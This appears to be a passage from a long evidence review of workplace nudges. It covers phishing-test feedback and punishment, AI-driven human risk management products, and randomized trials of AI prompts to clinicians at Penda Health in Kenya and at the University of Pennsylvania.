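That would be a reason to keep lessons and reminders separate. Lain and colleagues propose teaching in dedicated sessions and making phishing tests more like fire drills, in which employees practise reporting emails that are openly labelled as tests. Employers would also no longer have to deceive their staff, which some people consider manipulative. None of these experiments tested such a drill.

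### Feedback for people who didn't click

A large health company in Florida tried correcting a much wider group than those who had failed. Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, report results for 10,844 of its employees, whom they tested in three waves between July 2021 and March 2022. Each employee received two fake emails, two weeks apart. Clicking a link or opening an attachment counted as a failure.

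The researchers randomly decided who would get feedback on the first email. Among those chosen, employees who had fallen for it immediately saw a page with tips and advice to report suspicious emails in future. Those who had neither fallen for it nor reported it got an email a week later congratulating them on not falling for the scam and stressing the importance of reporting. Everyone who had reported the first email received congratulations, so the trial can't show whether feedback affects them.

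Among people who had fallen for the first email, 50% of those who got no feedback fell for the next one, compared with 40% of those who got feedback. Among people who had ignored the first email, the rates were 22% without feedback and 20% with it. Both differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the three waves, though not always within a single wave.

The ten-point improvement looks much more impressive than the two-point one, but it applied to far fewer people. Only about 9% of staff fell for the first email, while about 80% ignored it. Weighting each effect by the size of its group gives the effect on the whole workforce:

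0.09 × 10 + 0.80 × 2 = 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 percentage points

In a company of 1,000 people, feedback would prevent about 25 failures on the next test, nine among people who had clicked and sixteen among people who hadn't. Because the published rates are rounded to whole numbers, the total could be from about 16 to 34 failures, even before allowing for chance.

The click-triggered page therefore produced only about a third of the benefit. Its effect of 0.9 points is of the same order as the San Diego result, where the page also reached too few people. The rest of the benefit came from an email to people who had done nothing wrong. That email praised them and made a request, without threatening them or teaching them to spot scams, so it is some of the best evidence that these messages work as reminders. It also raised the share of recipients who reported the second fake email from 7% to 10%. The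 page for people who had clicked did not significantly increase reporting.

Bender and colleagues say the feedback may have worked through knowledge, fear of future punishment or emotion, though they think emotion is unlikely after two weeks. They call the feedback a "just-in-time" intervention, but they didn't compare immediate feedback with later feedback for people who had clicked.

### How long the effect lasts

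The Florida trial can't show whether the improvement lasted, because it had only one later test and a two-week follow-up. People who had ignored the first email got their feedback just a week before that second test. The Swiss experiment that favoured reminders has much the same limitation, since it ended after six weeks.

Longer studies suggest that the effect fades quickly. A Dutch experiment with 33,016 employees of 667 small and medium-sized firms varied the gap between two fake emails. People who clicked saw a page on how they could have recognised the scam. According to the OECD's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs*, 9.9% of employees who had received a first email about a month earlier clicked on the next one, compared with 19.8% of those who hadn't yet received any. After gaps of 2.5 or 3.5 months, the researchers found no significant effect. In *Falling and failing (to learn)*, an academic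 account of the same experiment, Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues (2025) describe even the short-term effect as "non-systematic", so the halving after one month may overstate what an employer can expect.

Other results are roughly consistent with this. The Dutch ministry still saw a benefit after 40 days. *Effect of Information Security Training and Services on Employees’ Compliance* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2018) found that training made employees less likely to open spam, but for no longer than three months. An employer who relies on reminders would therefore have to repeat them every month or so, which risks alert fatigue. Some of the Swiss interviewees wanted more tests, but others already wanted fewer.

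### Punishment

Fear can change behaviour. Kim, Lee and Kim (2020), in *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*, tested a much harsher response than a copied email. According to Bender and colleagues, the researchers sent a fake phishing email to staff at a medium-sized manufacturer and punished a random selection of those who fell for it. A member of the security team visited these employees, who temporarily lost access to the internal network and had to write a note explaining what they had done. They also learned that their annual appraisal might suffer.

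This lowered their failure rate on a second fake email by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the Florida page. The companies and emails differed, so the 15-point difference doesn't measure how much punishment adds. Still, an effect this large makes it harder to assume that the threat in the Swiss warning email did nothing.

Even after punishment, these employees failed about twice as often as colleagues who hadn't fallen for the first email. Employers can also punish only the people they catch. If 9% of staff fell for the first email, as in Florida, a 25-point improvement among them would lower the failure rate of the whole workforce by about 2.2 points. The Florida company achieved slightly more by sending friendly messages to a much larger group. Kim and colleagues also found that people in higher positions were more likely to fall for phishing, with or without training or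 punishment. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on managers to correct their staff.

The British security research centre CREST compared mild and harsh responses to falling for phishing in a single experiment. Participants who fell for it got a brief training message, had to take a course, or lost part of their performance pay. All three responses made participants less susceptible. The course and the loss of pay also made them more anxious, increased their mental workload and seemed less fair to them. The course reduced their performance on their task as well. The brief message had none of these drawbacks. In a separate survey of people who run security awareness programmes, CREST found that more than 90% of organisations used sanctions.

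## Security prompts timed by a risk score

Phishing tests let an employer observe each person only a few times a year. Security companies now sell software that uses data on what employees do every day to give each one a risk score. It sends prompts to people it rates as risky or detects doing something risky. The companies call this human risk management. Unlike the training pages in the phishing experiments, many of these products use AI to choose, time or write the message.

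### From signals to a score

KnowBe4, which sold UC San Diego Health its yearly course, now offers such a platform. Techzine's *KnowBe4 evolves from security training to human risk management* describes it from an interview with Martin Kraemer, who promotes security awareness for the company. Kraemer says that training staff once a year is "as good as not training them at all".

The platform first collects signals from simulated phishing and from the employer's existing security tools, which report when someone clicks a suspicious link, tries to upload a file to an unauthorised service or visits a flagged website. The employer's staff directory adds each person's role. Living Security's *The Power of Real-Time Security Awareness Nudges* (2026), a page by another vendor, lists three sources: employees' behaviour, the systems that control what each person can access, and data on current attacks.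 Access matters because a mistake by an administrator who can open every file may do far more damage than the same mistake by a trainee.

KnowBe4's software then turns the signals into a score for each user and one for the whole organisation, using more than 100 indicators in seven domains. Techzine doesn't give the formula, so its readers can't tell whether a click on a test email counts for more than an attempted upload.

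If an employee tries even once to send sensitive information to an outside address, KnowBe4's platform adjusts her risk profile and sends her coaching about it. Living Security says its AI adapts the tone and urgency of a prompt to both the person and the action, and that the prompt can appear in Slack, Microsoft Teams or email.

Security teams use the scores to decide which threats, departments and roles need attention. Techzine doesn't mention whether employees or their managers can see individual scores. A poor record can lead to restrictions. Kraemer describes a warehouse worker who kept failing phishing tests despite several rounds of training. The solution was to disable links in all of that worker's emails, since the job didn't involve clicking any. This was probably more useful than another lesson, but it blocked the risky action instead of nudging the worker to avoid it.

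Living Security advises employers to explain that the prompts are "designed to be helpful guides, not a form of surveillance". But the software has to monitor what people do to send them, and that monitoring may itself affect workers.

### A system with published rules

Vendors rarely reveal how their triggers work, but *TrainShield* (Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues, 2026) lists the points an experimental browser extension adds for each suspicious feature of a web page. At eight points, the extension interrupts the user with a lesson. A page at "paypa1.com" gets four points for imitating a well-known brand, two for containing a password field and two more if its address includes "login", which is enough to trigger the lesson.

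A harmless page can also reach eight points. A conference website would do so if its organisers had registered the address three weeks ago (six points), used a free security certificate (one point) and chosen a long name (one point). Pizzenti and colleagues accept such false alarms because they "still produce learning opportunities". But people may learn the wrong thing, because when the extension passes the warning sign to a language model, it also states as fact that the user is on a phishing page. The model is then likely to explain the dangers of a harmless conference website.

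The model writes a multiple-choice question and a brief explanation of the danger and how to avoid it. It adapts the language to the user's knowledge, which the extension estimates at the start. Users rate their own knowledge of three topics from 1 to 5 and answer one question on each. A wrong answer lowers the estimate more if they had rated themselves highly. Three questions are weak evidence of what someone knows, but the result only decides whether the user gets the basic or the advanced version.

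The extension also looks for card numbers, bank account numbers and email addresses in text that a user is about to submit. If it finds any, it disables the submit button. To send the text unchanged, the user has to complete the training and acknowledge the risk. This burdens the user considerably more than the bar above an Outlook message does.

Eighteen people tried the extension for about two weeks. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the claim that it was better than traditional training at 4.2 on average, but the relevance and clarity of the questions at 3.8. Some couldn't see what a question had to do with the action the extension had just stopped. Others got advice, such as installing a VPN (software that encrypts an internet connection), that might conflict with company policy. Pizzenti and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about behaviour.

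A better language model might fix the irrelevant questions. In a second test, six security experts rated the output of four models, and the larger ones did much better than a small one. These ratings don't show whether better text leads to safer choices. In the 2021 Swiss experiment, a warning that gave reasons worked hardly any better than a short one.

### How much a click reveals

A personal score is useful only if it identifies people who are likely to make the next mistake. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, which covers 19,341 employees of an American university over 17 phishing tests, gives some idea of how well one click predicts another. Among employees who clicked on one test email, 20.0% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked.

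But most people don't click on any given email, so most of the clicks on the next one come from them. About 12.5% of the emails in the study drew a click. In a workforce of 1,000, about 125 people would click on one email, and 25 of them would click on the next. Of the other 875, about 81 would click on the next. A system that sent prompts only to the 125 would miss about three quarters of the people who are about to click. Scores that use a longer history and other signals should do better, though it is unclear by how much.

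The study also tries to separate two explanations for repeat clicking. Some people may be more prone to click for lasting reasons, such as a job full of urgent emails, or clicking and seeing the lesson may itself change what they do next. The study estimates that this experience raises the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and concludes that lasting differences explain most repeat clicking. The lower estimate clearly supports that conclusion, but at the higher one, the experience would account for about two thirds of the raw 10.8-point gap. Lasting differences make these products' risk scores more accurate, while a harmful effect of clicking and being corrected would be a reason not to send such lessons.

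AI can also make scores harder to compare. KnowBe4 uses it to generate test emails tailored to a person's industry, job and region. The San Diego trial showed how much the lure matters, so an employee may get a worse score because the software wrote her a more convincing email. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that a language model had written about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. The odds that people said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. These are survey answers, and real clicks may differ, but a fair score would have to allow for the difficulty of each test.

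A risk label can also be uninformative because it applies to too many people. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) sorted people into types, and its "High-Risk User" type covered the vast majority of the sample. An employer who gave extra prompts to that group would be prompting nearly everyone. The study recommends personalised training but didn't test any.

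### The Phishing Funnel Model

The best field evidence for prompts based on predicted risk comes from the Phishing Funnel Model, a machine-learning system that Ahmed Abbasi and colleagues introduced in 2021. It predicts how far a particular person will go with a particular phishing website. The funnel has four stages: visiting the site, browsing it, considering it legitimate and intending to make a transaction there.

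The prediction uses facts about the user, the threat and the security tool that is supposed to protect the user. Because the stages come in a fixed order, the system builds on a cumulative-link mixed model, a statistical method for ordered outcomes. In its standard form, such a model says:

log-odds of reaching a stage = effect of the user, threat and tool + personal baseline − hurdle for that stage

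The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The hurdle rises with each stage. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1 for one employee, and the four hurdles are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Her chances of reaching the four stages are then 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%. A colleague whose baseline is one unit higher has chances of 88%, 73%, 50% and 27%. He is about a fifth more likely to visit the site, but more than twice as likely to intend to hand over money or data. The Phishing Funnel Model uses this structure in a support vector machine, a method that learns from past cases how to separate outcomes.

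The researchers first tested the Phishing Funnel Model for 12 months in two organisations, on 1,278 employees and 49,373 encounters with phishing. It predicted employees' behaviour better than rival models. They then ran a three-month trial in which 1,218 employees received warnings guided by the Phishing Funnel Model, warnings guided by other prediction models, or standard warnings. Those whose warnings followed the Phishing Funnel Model were significantly less likely to interact with phishing sites than the other employees.

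The comparison groups also received warnings, so the trial measures what better predictions add to a warning system. That is the right comparison for an employer who already has warnings and is deciding whether to personalise them. The trial doesn't validate the scores that vendors sell. The Phishing Funnel Model predicts one person's response to one website, whereas a commercial score summarises months of varied behaviour in a general rating, which may trigger a lesson instead of a warning.

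### Warnings before the act and lessons after it

A warning is meant to change the decision a person is making now, so it doesn't matter if she forgets it by the afternoon. A lesson after a mistake can help only with later decisions, so she has to remember it, recognise a different scam weeks later and be paying attention at the time. Researchers judge a warning by what people do with the email or website that carries it, and a lesson by what they do with the next one.

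Warnings depend on the software recognising the threat. The warnings that worked well in the 2021 Swiss experiment were always right. Suppose that two of the 1,000 emails an employee receives in a month are phishing. A filter that catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the others will show her 12 warnings, ten of them false. That can cause alert fatigue, and she may also start to assume that any email without a warning is safe. A lesson could in principle help with the emails that the filter misses.

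Warnings also reach everyone who opens a flagged message, while lessons after a click reach only those who clicked, which is one reason the lessons did so little in San Diego. So neither the weak results for lessons nor the success of warnings is evidence about the other method.

Vendors' descriptions tend to blur the difference between prompts that come before a risky action and messages that come after it. Living Security's main example is a prompt that appears when an employee is about to upload a file. KnowBe4's "real-time coaching" responds to risky actions that another security tool has detected, so the employee may have already clicked the link, in which case the message is a lesson even if it arrives within ten seconds.

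### Trials of tailored training

Matching the training to the person is a large part of what these products promise. Schöni, Roch and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Match*, tested this in a randomised experiment without AI. They recruited 342 people online and scored each person's skill at dealing with phishing. In one group, people with low scores got videos, an interactive quiz and reminder banners; those with medium scores got the quiz and banners; and those with high scores got only the banners. A second group got one of these three packages at random. A third group watched only the videos.

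People with matched training improved more at detecting phishing emails than people with randomly chosen training, but by only 4 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 13). The difference on the overall skill score was not statistically significant either. The abstract calls the effects "most pronounced in the personalised condition", and the estimates were larger there, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment may also have understated the benefit of matching, since about a third of the people with randomly chosen training would have received the right package anyway.

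Schöni and colleagues also found that people who started with low scores improved the most, though some of that improvement would probably have happened without training. More practically, matching meant that skilled people could skip the videos and the quiz. But everyone took the final test straight after the training and knew they were judging emails, so the experiment can't show what they would do at work. Across all the groups, accuracy on phishing emails rose by 15 percentage points, while accuracy on genuine ones fell by 5 points.

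*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) tests AI-tailored training. In a pilot study at a university, average quiz accuracy rose by 20–25% among people who used an AI system called CyberGLA, and only modestly among those who used training from the vendor Mimecast. A third group had no training. The results give some reason to run a larger trial. But like the experiment by Schöni and colleagues, the pilot measured answers to questions, so an employer can't tell from it whether staff would click on fewer phishing links.

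*A Quantitative Field Study of a Persuasive Security Technology in the Wild* measured what people actually did, but it didn't use AI or tailor messages to individuals. A university emailed all its staff about compulsory security training, and each email used one of four appeals, chosen at random. The "authority" appeal stressed that the training was mandatory, and the "unity" appeal said that all staff could contribute to security. The other two mentioned the terms staff had accepted with their IT accounts and the university's efforts to protect their data. Two weeks later, staff who hadn't started the training got a reminder with the same kind of appeal.

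The unity message worked better than the authority message, but the differences were small. No group got a plain notice, so the study can't show whether any of the appeals was better than none. It also measured only whether staff took up the training, not its effect on security. Given the San Diego results for the yearly course, persuading more people to take training may not make an organisation safer.

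### Claims without a controlled test

Several central claims for human risk management products seem to have no published controlled trial supporting them. These include Living Security's claims that its kind of AI prompt reduces risk immediately and avoids alert fatigue, and KnowBe4's claim that its AI finds the best time to deliver training. There also seems to be no such trial showing that coaching people according to a commercial risk score leads to fewer real breaches. The claims may be true, and the Phishing Funnel Model makes it more plausible that prediction can improve warnings, but buyers currently have to take the claims largely on trust.

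Some vendors do cite research, but it doesn't always support the product. NINJIO's *Study* (2026) claims that continuous training "cuts phishing risk in half", relying on the study by Tóth and colleagues, which had no untrained comparison group. NINJIO, which sells personalised coaching, also cites a finding that fake emails appealing to people's sociable side were 3.7 times as effective as neutral ones, and concludes that coaching must be personalised too. But that finding compares ways of fooling people, so it doesn't show that personalised coaching protects them better than a generic reminder.

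## AI prompts to clinicians in Kenya and Pennsylvania

Most claims for AI-timed security coaching have not been tested in a controlled trial, but two health systems have tested AI prompts to clinicians in large randomised trials. In Kenya, a language model checks nearly everything a clinician records during a visit. In Pennsylvania, software predicts which cancer patients may die within six months and prompts their clinicians to have one particular conversation with them.

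The Kenyan system, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship and treats patients of all ages for almost anything. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change anything.

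OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician had recorded only the tonsillitis. AI Consult returned an alert about the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

A red pop-up is a nudge because it forbids nothing and clinicians can dismiss it with a click. It may no longer be one once someone starts counting how often each clinician disregards it.

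### Choosing when to interrupt

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and often ignored advice that Penda's reviewers thought correct. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for that version's fullest advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The advice included a harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted 67 of these at least in part. The doctors found safety concerns in the clinicians' own first notes in 547 visits, and the advice reduced a risk in only 118 of these, about a fifth. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

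Penda responded to the low uptake by making the checks automatic, so it had to decide when to run them. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and found changing it awkward. A check that ran too early would flag omissions the clinician was about to fill in. Penda compromised by running the check when the clinician left a field in the record.

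Running a check when the clinician left a field caused a problem in testing. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing, closing it counted as leaving the current field. That triggered another check of a half-written note, which could produce another red alert. Korom and colleagues call this a "painful cycle" that led to alert fatigue. The engineers stopped this by changing the system so that closing an alert no longer triggered a check.

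Written instructions to the model set the threshold for a red alert, with examples of what deserves each colour. Penda wanted missing vital signs to trigger red, since a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. But the model also returned red for real gaps in the patient's history that Penda's clinicians had no time to fill, so Penda relaxed that instruction. OpenAI mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. The green tick mattered too, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

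These accounts of alert fatigue come from developers who watched and questioned users. Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to stricter or looser thresholds, so the best threshold is unknown. Clinicians with the new version received 155,450 responses, or seven to eight per visit. At the start, nearly half of visits produced a red response on the first check of at least one field.

Korom and colleagues also had independent doctors look for errors in the records, to check whether the colours corresponded to them. The table shows how often the doctors found an error for each final colour the model returned.

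| Type of error | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red marked the worse records, though a third of the treatment plans that ended green also contained an error. For tests, the colour did not indicate which records were worse. A clinician who learned to ignore red alerts about tests would have lost little, but she might then start ignoring those about diagnosis and treatment too.

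### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits (about 5.5 percentage points) and one treatment error in every 14 (about 7 percentage points). These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

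Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among the rest. If those with the tool had simply been obeying the alerts, their share would have stayed the same.

The tool had achieved much less in February. Diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4% lower, and either reduction could have been due to chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then began coaching clinicians individually, telling each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and which decile that put them in among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

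Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during February, so the timing doesn't prove that the coaching caused the change. But the 16% and 13% results came from a package that included a personal score visible to management. Like the Swiss warning email that went to the employee's manager, the package combined a prompt with social pressure. Another organisation that installed only the software might get results closer to February's.

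OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda.

### Better care or better notes

The doctors who rated these visits judged only the written record, so they couldn't tell a clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer from one who never asked. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

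This problem is worst for history taking, where the tool also appeared to help most. It affects treatment too, because the raters counted a missing follow-up plan as a fault, and a clinician can fix that by adding a sentence to the record. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines. A prescription is something the clinician did, but whether it seems appropriate still depends partly on the notes. An antibiotic looks unnecessary if the clinician recorded only a cough, but reasonable if she also recorded three days of fever and fast breathing.

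Hiding the clinician's group from the raters doesn't solve this, because they can still see the fuller notes. A shared preference for thorough notes could create a false difference between the groups. The raters' agreement with each other was also only modestly better than chance, but that is a separate problem, because random disagreement tends to hide real differences.

The apparent reduction in treatment errors grew from 13% to between 19% and 22% when OpenAI's models did the rating. Korom and colleagues suggest this may reflect Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to pass one language model's checks, which may have led other language models to rate the notes more favorably.

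Ratings of records are a process measure, which covers what people did or wrote. To check the final outcome, whether patients got better, Penda's staff phoned them eight days after the visit. Of those treated with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the gap, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

Patients' behaviour can also mislead. Of those who had received inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Presumably some patients came for an antibiotic and left satisfied because they got one. A tool that stopped needless prescriptions could therefore look worse if judged by how many patients seek care elsewhere.

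### The trial of patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured AI Consult's effect on patients. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a diagnosis that was missed. Researchers phoned the patients, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group it came from.

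Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool and the adjusted odds of failure were lower, but neither result shows a clear effect.

Raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects when the two groups' patients come from different places. Suppose one of two clinics, Clinic A, sees sicker patients, and most of its clinicians happen to have the tool.

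| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

In these invented figures, the tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic means comparing patients within each row.

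The real trial was uneven in a similar way because it randomized clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The statistical model also allows for differences between clinicians, so one busy clinician with many failures has less influence on its results than on the raw totals.

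The adjusted figure is the better guide for these reasons, but it is based on 196 failures among 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across all clinics.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, adding that it was not statistically significant. The 23% is the decrease in the adjusted odds of treatment failure. A reader could easily take it to mean that fewer patients had treatment failures in the tool group than in the comparison group, when eight more did.

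### Why a real benefit could stay hidden

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The 2025 study gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.74%, or by about 2.6 patients per 1,000. The true effect would probably be smaller, since some patients get worse despite good care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. These patients recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake.

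A standard calculation, using the trial's own adjustment for similarities between patients of the same clinician, suggests that confirming a fall to 1.74% would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000. The trial estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. This result is compatible with both the earlier study and no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

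The process measures improved again. The panel rated the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. But the researchers found no clear difference in the acts they could count: correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and referrals of malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed moderate improvements. Still, if the tool had changed care as much as it changed the ratings, one might expect some sign of it here.

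Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents. The researchers thought of this comparison only after the trial, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

### A thousand red alerts

Poor advice doesn't seem to be the main reason for the modest results. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424. It rated the advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and was neutral about the other 40. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told Michigan Public that the advice is seldom wrong but helps only about half the time.

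Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Those 716 could include at most the 195 cases where clinicians followed the advice fully. The panel must therefore have thought at least 521 of the 805 departures from the advice unjustified, so most departures weren't clinicians sensibly overruling a bad alert.

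The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use of the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues think uneven use may have weakened its effect. Penda's coaching in 2025 suggests that pressure can raise compliance. But pressure could raise compliance with the 42 bad alerts as well as the good ones, and clinicians had adopted more than half of the earlier version's harmful suggestions without any pressure.

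### Prompting a conversation with cancer patients

The University of Pennsylvania Health System tried a much narrower prompt. Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of their wishes, and oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could prompt more serious illness conversations, in which clinicians explore what patients understand about their illness and what they want from treatment.

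Every Thursday, a machine-learning model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The nudge had three parts:

- The clinician received an email that counted her conversations in the past four weeks and compared her with her colleagues.
- The email linked to a list of up to six of the following week's patients with the highest risk, leaving out anyone below 10%.
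- On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, she got a text message suggesting the conversation, unless she had opted out for that patient or the conversation had recently taken place.

The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, in random order. They divided nine clinics into eight groups. No group had the nudge for the first four weeks. Every four weeks after that, two more groups started getting it, until all eight had it in the final period. The design lets researchers compare each clinic with itself before the switch and with clinics still waiting, which helps separate the effect of the nudge from other changes over the same months.

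The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Among high-risk patients, clinicians recorded a conversation after 3.6% of visits without the nudge and 15.2% with it. Across all patients, the rates were 1.3% and 4.6%. Conversations became more common even with patients the software had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had got into the habit of thinking about who might be near death.

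Clinicians received weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues for about a year before the trial and while they waited for the nudge to start. The increase therefore came on top of any effect of peer comparison, which suggests that the patient list and the text messages caused most of it.

A follow-up trial at Pennsylvania supports this reading. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) gave all 163 clinicians the text reminders and tested two additions, a weekly comparison with colleagues and a short questionnaire to prepare patients for the conversation. Within six months, clinicians had recorded a conversation with 11.2% of high-risk patients in the group with reminders alone, 11.5% with either addition alone, and 14.1% with both. The gain from combining them was barely statistically significant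 (p = 0.049).

These trials also relied on records, and a conversation counted only if the clinician filled in a particular template. Part of the increase could therefore be conversations that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. All recorded discussions of future care rose by about as much, from 5.8% to 17.5% of visits with high-risk patients, so clinicians weren't merely switching templates.

### Chemotherapy near the end of life

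Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the same trial for 40 weeks. The conversation rate for high-risk patients was 3.4% without the nudge and 13.5% with it. These rates give a raw odds ratio of about 4.5, which fell to 2.62 after adjustment for clinic and period. Visits with the nudge tended to come later and from a different mix of clinics, which probably explains part of the raw difference. All the clinics had the nudge for the last 24 weeks, so there was no untreated comparison group during that time.

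The researchers also used the longer follow-up to study patients who died. Among those whose last visit came before the nudge, 10.4% received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their final 14 days, compared with 7.5% of those whose last visit came after it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57), a far stronger effect than the raw odds ratio of about 0.70. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had such late treatment, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. Among the high-risk patients the nudge targeted, the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers found no clear change in hospice use, intensive care or deaths in hospital.

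This is closer to a patient outcome than a note in a file, but it doesn't measure whether patients got what they wanted. In the follow-up trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 62% of the patients who answered the questionnaire said they would go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Less treatment could be a loss for some of them, which is one reason it matters who chooses a nudge's goal. The trials didn't measure patients' quality of life or distress.

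Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a stronger intervention on 562 patients with advanced cancer. An algorithm identified the patients, and the system ordered a palliative care consultation by default, which clinicians could cancel if they gave a reason. Unlike a text message, the default did not rely on a busy clinician to act. With the default, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and 6% received late drug treatment, compared with 16%.

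### One act or everything

The Pennsylvania prompt is for a single action, which the clinician knows before the patient arrives. An AI Consult alert may concern any symptom, test, diagnosis or drug, so the clinician has to work out what action it calls for and whether the alert is right, often with the patient in front of her. That may be why partial compliance was the most common response in Kenya.

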